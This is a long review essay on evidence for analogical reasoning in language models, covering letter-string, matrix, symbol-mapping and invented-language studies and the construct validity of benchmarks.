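Evidence for this view depends on the problems being new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues wrote the matrix and letter-string problems from scratch, and as far as they know, nobody had used the matrix format before. Web pages discuss other letter-string problems, but GPT-3 could not describe them or give examples when asked. The word and story problems came from existing collections, but GPT-3 couldn't complete partial items from them. These checks are useful but not conclusive, since a model may benefit from text it can't recite. GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the study that made the tumour problem famous, but it didn't give the published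 solution without the general's story. This suggests that it hadn't simply remembered the solution. The story might still have helped it recall the solution, so Webb and colleagues advise caution about this result.

New wording is also not enough, because the matrices still use familiar rules such as counting in twos. When the rule is that a digit stays constant, copying the digit above gives the right answer. A model that solves these problems has applied a familiar pattern to new digits, which is more than recall but well short of general reasoning. The argument is stronger when the problem's structure is new, combining relations in a way that is unlikely to appear in the model's training data. The two-digit grid above comes closer, because the solver has to separate the positions and find a different rule for each.

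Webb and colleagues later pointed to another example, in which p q r becomes p q s and the model must change "cold cool warm" in the same way, to "cold cool hot". The model may know both the alphabet and the order of temperatures from its training, but it has to connect them. GPT-3 did well on such problems, though they used only five series of real-world concepts.

A model can't have stored the answer to a new problem, but it may still solve it with a narrow method that fails when the problem changes slightly. Hodel and West (2023) argue in *Response* that GPT-3 used such methods, because it failed even easy variants of the letter-string problems. Tasks whose structure is itself unusual would provide better evidence, and later researchers have designed some.

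### Mapping words to symbols

In structure-mapping theory, the solver starts with the relations already laid out. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wanted to test an earlier step, working out which of a thing's many properties matter. One of their problems, shortened here, looks like this:

```
horse      ****
ant        !!!!!!
chicken    !!
human      ?
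```

The number of symbols is the number of legs, and the asterisk means "mammal", so the answer is two asterisks. A person or model that knows all about horses still has to ignore their size, diet and speed. Musker and colleagues gave similar problems to 194 students at Brown University, most of them undergraduates, and to seven language models. Only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did well enough to compare closely with people. GPT-3 did much worse, and the researchers conclude that earlier claims of human-level analogy may have been premature.

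In the basic version of another task, a square is written as CCC, a rectangle as ccc, and a circle as CC, and the solver must find the symbols for an oval. None of the three models did significantly worse than people. However, a solver can get "cc" from the symbols alone. When the words were removed, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90 percent of the time, so success on the basic version doesn't show that a model used the words.

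In a harder version, V stands for the torso, M for the head, Z for the foot, and V#V for a shirt. The solver must find the symbols for a hat. The answer is M#M, because a hat goes on the head as a shirt goes on the torso. Several other answers fit the symbol pattern, so a solver that ignored the words would be right only about 25 percent of the time. People and Claude 3 both scored about 70 percent. GPT-4 and Llama scored about 35 percent, which suggests that they made little use of the words.

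All three models also responded differently from people to other changes. Reordering the rows lowered the models' scores but not people's. When unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" replaced the meaningful ones, people's scores fell by about 15 percentage points from the basic version, while Claude 3's fell by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Both models could complete the pattern when there were no words, so they had the necessary skill but failed to ignore irrelevant information. Unrelated words also distracted people, whose scores were about 50 points lower when only the last word was unrelated than when there were no words.

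On problems like the one about legs, Claude 3's scores did not differ significantly from people's in any condition. GPT-4 scored about 70 percent to people's 40 when two non-numerical properties determined the symbols, but did much worse than people when the number of symbols mattered. It also failed a simpler check that required the right number of characters but no analogy, so Musker and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to weak counting. Webb and colleagues give a similar explanation for errors on some of the altered letter strings.

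Claude 3's results are the best evidence here for a flexible ability, because they cover several unusual tasks, including one where the symbols alone are little help. But the finding that it matched people is imprecise, because each condition had only about 15 people, too few to detect a moderate difference. Musker and colleagues think it possible, though increasingly unlikely, that many separate rules of thumb explain the successes. The effects of row order and irrelevant words suggest that even a competent model may work differently from a person.

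### Rules for invented languages

Another way to test for abstraction is to make the right answer an unlikely piece of text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow rules for invented languages, described in plain English without any sample output. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman and colleagues test a strong version of the idea, that patterns such as which symbols tend to occur together can explain everything a language model does.

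The researchers used five model settings: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step "thinking". Each setting produced 50 outputs per rule. In one experiment, the models wrote stories from three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third described these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the cleaned stories.

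| Model | English story | English story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

If the models had only been echoing the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. Showing the models the pairs had a small effect, but telling them to use the pairs had a far larger one. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the measure counts letter pairs whether or not the story makes sense, so gibberish could score well.

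A second set of rules concerned meaning. The models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions also called for the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, the two verbs became less similar in every model. Verbs close together in ordinary text usually have related meanings, so the models were departing from that pattern.

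The translation tasks are the most demanding and have answer keys. In one, the ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, where the past is -jx, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. The task combines about 15 such constraints. All the models came closer to the key than random strings did, but this is weak evidence because reusing letters from the prompt would help. A harder task prevents such reuse by requiring an answer in digits and punctuation that don't appear in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the key was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking and 0.06 for GPT-4o, while OLMo and Llama scored zero.

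Qwen with thinking sometimes matched the answer keys exactly, which is very hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. Ordinary text gives almost no support to the correct strings and often favours different ones, so the model must have used what the instructions meant. It is also unlikely to have recalled the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. This check is incomplete because the full training data of GPT-4o and Qwen are not public.

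Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that models can use such abstractions under some conditions, but not how reliably they do so, and the researchers do not claim that the models understand as people do. An existence proof refutes the strong hypothesis, but many critics hold a weaker one. McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests suggested that models follow a procedure that partly works and are biased towards likely text, and the sharp drop in performance on the harder translation task fits that account well. The tasks also differ importantly from analogies, in which the solver has to discover the rule from an example, because the prompt states the rule and the model has to apply it.

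### Prediction and later training

Most of the successful models had further training after learning to predict text, so their results don't show that prediction alone produced the ability to reason by analogy. Some of the best evidence comes from Webb and colleagues, who tested four versions of GPT-3, including one trained only by prediction, first on web text and then on computer code. That version did well on the digit matrices and letter strings, which supports the claim that prediction can be enough. But it was close to chance on word analogies, on which the original version, trained only on web text, did fairly well. If prediction had produced one general ability to reason by analogy, further training on code should not have made the model better at one kind of problem and much worse at another. These versions seem to have had several narrower abilities that depended on the training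 text.

In the invented-language experiments, Llama was the only model without later training to follow instructions, and its results were the weakest. When told to write in the new language, it used rare letter pairs barely more often than when it had only seen them listed. But it did adjust its verbs as instructed, and it beat random strings on the easier translation task. Training a model only to continue text does little to make it treat a prompt as a request, so Llama may have represented some rules without acting on them. Zimmerman and colleagues looked only at outputs, so they could not tell whether this happened or Llama failed to grasp the rules.

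## The view that understanding is graded and each test needs validating

Some researchers doubt that asking "does it understand?" will ever settle cases like Llama's failure to write in an invented language. They think "understanding" covers several abilities, and that a system can have some without others, each to a different degree. They ask what a particular score is evidence for, and they expect the tester to argue, using data, that the score is evidence of the ability.

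### Different modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe two camps that disagree about whether language models understand language. Those who think they do cite the models' fluent text and high scores on language benchmarks, where Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people. Sceptics reply that the models have no experience of what their words describe. A person connects "tickle" to a sensation, but a model trained on text can connect it only to other words. Sceptics add that people readily attribute a mind to anything that produces fluent language, as users of the simple 1960s chatbot Eliza did.

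Mitchell and Krakauer think that both camps rely on intuitions that existing tests can't check. They describe human understanding as built from concepts, which are compact mental models of how things cause one another. Astronomy shows how such understanding develops. Ptolemy described the planets' motion with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Language models seem instead to store enormous numbers of correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call these correlations shortcuts if they came to do everything concepts do for people. They suggest that AI may already have new modes of understanding, and mention AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures with superhuman accuracy. They expect large statistical models to suit problems that need a lot of stored knowledge,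 and human understanding to suit those with little data and strong causal mechanisms.

This suggestion needs a limit, because without a standard anyone could call any success a new mode of understanding, including BERT's success from relying on the word "not". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor explain how to evaluate it. Requiring that the ability carry over to new cases would rule out successes like BERT's.

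An ability can carry over to changed problems to different degrees. Claude 3 could use relevant words to solve an analogy, but irrelevant ones easily distracted it. A single yes or no would leave out one of these facts. A more useful answer would include which changes a model can handle and how much each one lowers its accuracy.

### Errors in both directions

Shortcuts raise scores and auxiliary demands lower them, so together they can reverse a ranking. A hypothetical test has 100 word analogies with four options each. One item is "hand is to glove as foot is to …", with the options "sock", "lamp", "river" and "cloud". The test writer picked the wrong options at random, so in 80 items only the right answer is related to the last word of the question.

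System A has no grasp of analogy. It picks whichever option appears most often near the last word in ordinary text. It gets the 80 easy items right this way and guesses about 5 of the other 20 correctly, for a score of about 85. If the test writer had used "toe", "ankle" and "ball" as the wrong options, System A could not have found "sock" by word association.

System B finds the right relation in 90 of the 100 items, but the marking program rejects any answer that isn't in a strict computer-readable format. B gets the format wrong 40 percent of the time, however easy the item, so it scores 90 × 0.6 = 54. Ranking the two systems by score would put A above B, even though A can't do analogies at all.

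Better wrong options would expose A. The tester can diagnose B by giving it words to copy into the format, with no analogy to solve. If B copies them correctly 60 percent of the time, dividing 54 by 0.6 recovers the 90. This correction assumes that B makes format errors equally often on easy and hard analogies, which a real tester would have to check.

### Fair comparisons between people and machines

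The possibility of hidden ability matters most when researchers compare machines with people. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies cognitive scientists' distinction between performance and competence to ask when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises him as arguing that a comparison can mislead because testers give people and machines the same task in different ways. For example, a tester might give people full instructions and a practice problem but give a model only the problem.

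A comparison between machines and people can also be wrong about the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Musker and colleagues found that unrelated words distracted people as well as models, so a critic who assumed that people ignore such words would have mistaken a shared weakness for one found only in machines.

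Hu and Frank (2024) tested the idea directly in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They took it from child psychology, where infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, well before they can talk. Hu and Frank gave Webb and colleagues' digit matrices to 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In one version, the model had to write the missing digits. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed list of answers and counted the most probable as its choice.

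The two versions can give different results even though they use the same probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 20 percent to the right answer, less than 10 percent to each of the other answers on the list, and 30 percent to an answer that isn't on the list. It will probably write a wrong answer, but it will choose the right one from the list.

The models did better when choosing, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank measured it in log odds, where p is the share of right answers:

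gap = ln[p(choosing) / (1 − p(choosing))] − ln[p(writing) / (1 − p(writing))]

A model that scored 80 percent when choosing answers and 50 percent when writing them would have a log-odds gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.4.

Guessing complicates the matrix result. A model with no ability would sometimes choose the right answer from a list but would hardly ever write the right digits, so a weak model could score much higher on choosing than on writing without any hidden ability. Hu and Frank's grammar test avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50 percent in both versions. They either compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or asked the model which was more grammatical. Models generally did better when their probabilities were compared, and the gap was again smaller for larger models, although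 the statistical evidence was weaker.

They found no significant effect of size on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

Peter West and colleagues found that models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. Hu and Frank attribute this to the wrong options, which West's team had deliberately made tempting. A tester therefore can't assume that multiple choice removes the auxiliary demands. Because these demands affect small models more, an awkward format is a better explanation for a small model's failure than for a large one's.

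### Construct validity

Psychologists had to justify their tests of people long before anyone tested language models. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss four kinds of validity that a professional committee had distinguished. Predictive and concurrent validity are the simplest to check. An investigator, they write, gives people the test, independently measures the outcome of interest, and computes the correlation. For example, a university could correlate entrance exam scores with students' later grades. Content validity concerns whether the test items properly represent the subject.

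Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It matters most for qualities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly and no single outcome defines. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that researchers set out how the quality should relate to other qualities and to observable behaviour, and check whether test scores show those relations. They called this set of expected relations a nomological network.

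The same check applies to analogy tests. If digit matrices, word analogies and stories all measure one ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. GPT-3 did well on the matrices but poorly on the stories, which is evidence against treating the matrix score as a measure of analogical reasoning in general. The matrices could still be a good test of finding rules in digits.

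In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that before building a benchmark, AI researchers should set out a nomological network, which lists the tasks that make up an ability and states how it should relate to other abilities. They would then write and check a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and compare the correlations across many models with the ones they expected. Under a leading theory of human abilities, for instance, strong reasoning should correlate with good working memory, and Freiesleben expects it to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. He cites studies suggesting that language models can combine strong reasoning scores with poor working memory. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the human theory doesn't fit machines, and researchers can't tell which from the correlations. Freiesleben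 would usually suspect the benchmarks first. His paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a check of this kind on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. Yet with the prediction methods that worked best, Zhu could predict a model's score on a left-out economic benchmark slightly better from three underlying factors than from one. With other methods, one factor predicted better. A separate leaderboard column for economic tasks is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability.

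### What 445 benchmarks left out

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many of the benchmark papers included some basic elements of a validity argument.

| Element | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
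| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) concerned something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Nearly every paper had a weakness. If a paper doesn't argue that its benchmark is valid, the benchmark may still be valid, but readers can't tell whether it is. The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

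Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, to illustrate a validity argument. Its creators say that the problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues would estimate how much each problem depends on each skill. The problems also require arithmetic, but a tester could remove that demand by letting the model answer with an expression such as "3 × 12 + 5" and having a computer evaluate it. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They have doubts about treating success on these math problems as evidence of logical reasoning.

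### What commonsense scores predict

Predictive validity is easier to measure than construct validity, and Gevers and Daelemans (2026) measured it for commonsense benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They gave 23 open models four well-known benchmarks, including WinoGrande, whose items resemble the problem about the tree and the roof, and eight other tests that should require common sense. The benchmark scores were most useful for predicting how well models worked out what a character falsely believes and followed physical changes through a series of events. They were modestly useful for predicting how well models recognised what a sentence presupposes, and poor for predicting how well they handled sarcasm. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and one of the other tests.

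Gevers and Daelemans also tried versions of the four benchmarks that other researchers had repaired by removing or rewording items. Overall, these predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals did. Scores on WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with scores on the false-belief test, but scores on a paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35. Removing a known flaw from a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that its scores will be more predictive.

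The useful predictions may also have had little to do with common sense. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics, none of the remaining correlations was statistically significant. But 23 models are too few to rule out a real link, especially as one of the eight tests had only 31 items. The eight tests are themselves benchmarks, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show how a model behaves in actual use.

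### From one result to the next

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines the steps between a score and a decision. He uses "projectibility" to mean that a result justifies a conclusion about specified untested cases. He takes the problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Goodman's example, an object is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both the prediction that emeralds examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

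Scores are ambiguous in the same way. A model that solves every letter-string problem in the usual alphabet may be good at finding relations, or only at continuing familiar sequences. A single set of problems in an invented alphabet might show which is true, but a thousand more in the usual alphabet wouldn't.

Reynolds mainly argues that two sound results don't automatically combine into a third. A high score may show that a model can answer legal questions when given the relevant text, and a separate study may show that lawyers using an AI product write good memos. A law firm still can't infer much about the memos from the score, because the product, the task and the human checking all differ. As a real example of a missing step, Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false claims) because of how they had built them. When Magesh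 and colleagues later tested such tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

### Whether this view can excuse any failure

If a test's hidden demands can explain a model's failure, the model's defenders can always suggest one. They can blame the wording, then the format if new wording doesn't help, and then the layout. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal and partly intuitive. Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmark first could also protect a favourite theory from contrary evidence.

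The objection succeeds against a defender who names the demand only after the failure and never tests for it, but not against one who measures it as a separate skill, as Bean and colleagues recommend, because that measurement can support the excuse or weaken it. GPT-4 failed Musker and colleagues' separate counting check, which supported the excuse that it was weak at counting. Models mostly passed Lewis and Mitchell's check on invented alphabets, which weakened the excuse that the alphabet had confused them.

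Measuring a demand separately also limits how much it can explain. If system B had copied words into the required format correctly 95 percent of the time, correcting for its formatting errors would have raised its score only from 54 to about 57. The remaining errors would count against its grasp of analogy. The defender should also predict that removing the demand will raise the score by more than guessing can explain, and drop that explanation if it doesn't.

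Researchers need to decide in advance which skills are part of the ability they are testing. They disagree, for example, about whether counting is part of solving a letter-string analogy. They should also look for shortcuts that could explain a success as readily as they look for hidden demands that could explain a failure, and apply the same rules when testing people.

Excusing a model's failure on a test narrows the claim that can be made about its ability, even when the excuse is justified. A model that finds analogies only when the rows are in the right order and no irrelevant words appear has an ability, but a limited one. Someone who uses it on disordered, wordy problems will see the failures whatever their cause.

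## Altered letter strings and number matrices

Both sides of the dispute over altered letter strings accept that GPT-3 and GPT-4 miss many more problems when testers shuffle the alphabet, and that people's scores fall much less. Hodel and West, like Lewis and Mitchell, take this as a sign that the models rely on sequences from their training data and lack a general grasp of relations such as "next in order". Webb and colleagues reply that the models can reason about the relation but are bad at counting places in an unfamiliar list, which the problems also require. Their critics had already measured something close to this counting ability.

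### Problems in a shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West's *Response* used a single shuffled alphabet:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

They also widened the step between letters from one place to two, so that GPT-3 couldn't succeed by reciting a sequence. In their successor problem, abcd becomes abcf in the ordinary alphabet, so ijkl should become ijkn. In the shuffled alphabet, xylk becomes xylb, so tnjr should become tnja. They gave GPT-3 50 problems of each of the six types from the original 2023 study, and gave 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington 18 problems each.

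With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six types. In all four, the solver has to supply a letter that isn't in the target string: the next letter of a sequence, a later letter at the end, an earlier letter at the start, or the right letter in place of a wrong one. GPT-3 did about as well as before, and about as well as people, at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting a jumbled string. Hodel and West point out that these two types require only letters already in the target string. The students did well on all versions.

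The study has two weaknesses as evidence about abstraction. It used only one shuffled alphabet, and its check that GPT-3 could handle that alphabet was lenient. Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with ordinary one-place steps, and counted it as able to handle the alphabet if it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy. GPT-3 missed even that threshold on predecessor problems. A model that loses more than half its accuracy on this easier version may well be having trouble with the alphabet itself.

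Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made up "alphabets" of non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online, gave each of them 14 problems, and excluded four who failed attention checks. They tried three prompt wordings on the models and kept the one that worked best. The study was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but the accuracies below come from the 2024 preprint. They are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

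| | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

The first column shows the clearest gap between people and the models, but it averages across alphabets, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell when the alphabet changed. Lewis and Mitchell also separate the results by kind of alphabet. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped, most of all with symbols. The averages in the first column probably understate the gap, because symbol problems, on which the models did worst, made up 14 percent of people's answers but only 2 percent of the models'.

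The near tie between people and GPT-3 in the second column is misleading for a similar reason. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on symbol problems with a complication. People were tested on those problems and did badly, which lowered their score.

The harder problems provide little evidence about robustness, because a solver who already fails most of them in the ordinary alphabet can't do much worse in an altered one. In one with three complications, abc becomes abd and the solver must make the corresponding change to l l x k k x j j x i i x, where the letters are doubled, in reverse order and separated by x's. The intended answer replaces the l's with m's. People got only about a quarter of such problems right. Neither their accuracy nor the models' changed much with the alphabet.

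Lewis and Mitchell's participants also did better than the UCLA students in the 2023 study on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, while GPT-3 scored about the same as before. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that differences in procedure or participants explain the gap between the two groups. Either way, GPT-3's original lead over people on these problems depended partly on which people it was compared with.

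Lewis and Mitchell also classified a sample of wrong answers, about 160 each from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 184 from people. About 39 percent of people's errors followed some other rule that fitted the example, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. In one problem, b c f e d becomes b c d e f, and the intended rule is to sort the letters, so v t u s w should become s t u v w. Some people concluded instead that the third and fifth letters swap places, and answered v t w s u. The models' errors included some that few people made, such as answering in the ordinary alphabet when the prompt had supplied another. Reliance on training text would produce that mistake, but Lewis and Mitchell don't report how common it was.

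### Whether the problems require counting

Lewis and Mitchell discuss a problem in Hodel and West's alphabet in which b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. One way to solve it is to number the letters, starting with x as 1:

```
b f z t   =    6   7   8   9
b f z n   =    6   7   8  10
p d i c   =   21  22  23  24
p d i s   =   21  22  23  25
```

The last number goes up by one, so 24 becomes 25, and the 25th letter is s. The solver can also work without numbers, by seeing that n comes straight after t in the alphabet. The rule is then to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, which again gives p d i s.

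Webb and colleagues hold that solving these problems requires something like counting to find each letter's place in the alphabet. Language models are known to count badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still fail. To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. The prompt didn't mention code or positions, but the model usually wrote a short program to look up each letter's place in the alphabet, compared the places, and worked out the answer. It attempted 60 problems with steps of one place and 60 with steps of two. Two groups of people, one of 99 and one of 97, did the same kinds of problem.

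GPT-4 without code did clearly worse than people, but with code its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs. Webb and colleagues list the errors by type, so readers can calculate the number of right answers out of ten.

| Type of problem | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
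| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Repair a sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

Even with code, GPT-4 got none of the 20 repair problems right. But 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example, so they are not good evidence of a failure to reason. Overall, 46 percent of its errors were of this kind, close to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell found in people. People's accuracy varied across the six problem types in broadly the same way as GPT-4's, though ten problems per type is too few for a close comparison.

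Webb and colleagues also addressed the possibility that GPT-4 had seen the problems, which Hodel and West had put online before its training data ended. GPT-4 with code did about equally well when the problems used a new shuffled alphabet. An older version of GPT-4, whose training ended before the problems appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one. So memorized answers can't explain the improvement.

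It is less clear that counting explains why GPT-4 did better with code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code could reason at length, and it usually wrote out a plan before running anything. They also asked this version again whenever it declined to answer. Any of these differences could have helped, most obviously writing out the steps. Testing GPT-4 with written steps and no code would have separated the effect of counting from that of writing out the steps, but neither Webb and colleagues nor their critics did this.

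The one bad result in the top row of the table came when the added letter was two places further on, and GPT-4 got nine of the ten problems wrong. In those nine, it assumed that the step was one instead of using code to measure the step in the example, so it added the wrong letter. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right. Webb and colleagues treat this as more evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. It could equally be evidence against their view, because GPT-4 hadn't noticed that the new letter in the example wasn't the next one, and noticing such things is part of finding the relation.

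Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet given in the problem, which is what they designed the variants to test. They add that counting goes against the purpose of letter-string problems. Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded arithmetic from the start so that no problem would depend on facts such as t coming eleven letters after i.

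The worked example supports them, but it also shows another problem with the experiment. Turning b f z t into 6 7 8 9 replaces an unfamiliar sequence with a very familiar one, which removes the shuffling that made the problem a variant. Solving it then shows that GPT-4 can find relations among numbers in their usual order, which nobody had disputed.

GPT-4 does deserve some credit, though, for coming up with the translation by itself. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review that connects cognitive science with language processing, attributes the failures on new alphabets to three processes: retrieving what one knows, abstracting from it, and re-representing a problem, which means describing it in new terms so that a match appears. Numbering the letters is an effective re-representation. People don't need to write a program to do this, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge,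 but a model that does so can still reach an abstraction.

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters. It named the next letter correctly every time in both shuffled and symbol alphabets, and was 97 percent accurate on previous letters where the shuffle had changed the order. If a problem needed five such look-ups, each 97 percent reliable, GPT-4 would still find all five letters 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵ = 0.86). Its average on the simplest problems was 45 percent. Some of that shortfall comes from problems with more than one reasonable answer, which also lowered people's scores, and a look-up may be less reliable in the middle of a problem than when it is the whole question. Even so, trouble finding neighbouring letters looks too small to account for GPT-4's results.

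The older models' mistakes are easier to attribute to trouble finding the right letter in the shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 was only 82 percent accurate at naming the next letter when the shuffle had moved it, and GPT-3.5 was only 75 percent accurate at naming the previous one. Mistakes on steps of two places are also easier to explain this way, because the solver has to keep track of a distance. People also found these steps harder in Webb and colleagues' study, which doesn't fit easily with Hodel and West's finding that people did about equally well on every version.

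### Children and an alphabet of symbols

Adults may still do well on unfamiliar alphabets only because they are already good at these puzzles. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, at a school in the Netherlands, who were not especially good at them. They also tested 62 adults and four models. Each model took the test more than 50 times, with slightly different letters.

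The strings were short. In the first problem, a b becomes a c, and g h should become g i. Everyone solved five problems in the Latin alphabet, five matching ones in the Greek alphabet, and five in an invented list of symbols that began * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {. In symbols, the first problem was:

```
* @   becomes   * %
~ $   becomes   ?
```

The answer is ~ {, because % comes after @ in the list and { comes after $.

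| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama scored well above the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four models scored below them in the symbol alphabet. The children made many mistakes, but no more when the alphabet was new. A solver can evidently have high accuracy or robustness to new alphabets without having both.

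Some details of the procedure favoured people, and others favoured the models. The children heard the new alphabets described as "secret code" letters, and both adults and children may have improved with practice, since the same five rules appeared three times in the same order. The models could use earlier problems too, because each prompt included them along with the models' previous answers. The models also got a worked example that people didn't. But they had to answer immediately, in at most ten tokens, while the children had time to think.

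Accuracy also varied with the wording of the problem. Claude 3.5 scored between 53 and 88 percent across five phrasings, though in a small trial. The square-bracket format that Webb and colleagues had favoured worked less well with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues suggest this is because brackets are themselves symbols. Lewis and Mitchell used that format throughout, so the brackets may account for part of the drop they found with symbols.

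Stevenson and colleagues' most useful contribution to the counting dispute is a pair of follow-up tests. In the first, which resembles Lewis and Mitchell's check, the models saw an ordered list and had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did poorly with symbols on both this test and the analogies, so lacking this skill could explain its analogy failures. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on the test in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on analogies fell from 68 to 46 percent. GPT-4o could do the task in the Greek alphabet, but its accuracy on analogies still fell by 22 points there.

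The second test reduced each analogy to one rule, with questions such as "If c becomes d, what does h become?" and "If d becomes c, what does h become?" The four models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet and could repeat a letter in any alphabet. When the alphabet was made of symbols, all four had trouble moving one place back and moving two places.

The two tests are nearly the same, except that the first states the relation, as in "which symbol is one before this one?", while in the second the solver has to infer it from an example. Claude 3.5 could do the first with symbols but struggled with the second, so its difficulty seems to lie in inferring the relation. Analogy tests are meant to measure that ability, which makes these results better evidence for the critics than the shuffled alphabets were. However, there were only five items for each rule, and nobody has shown that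 the difficulty would persist if the model could write out its reasoning.

Going backwards in the alphabet was hard for people too. The children got 38 percent right on the one problem that used a previous letter, their worst result, and the models scored between 20 and 44 percent. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports the same weakness in two small open models, even with the ordinary alphabet. The models could mostly replace the last of three letters with the next one after seeing two examples, but replacing the first letter with the previous one was much harder. A Gemma model got the changed letter right in only 24 percent of cases, though it always correctly copied the last letter. This may be because a system that learned by predicting what comes next has had far more practice at going forwards, as Stevenson and colleagues also suggest about their own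 models.

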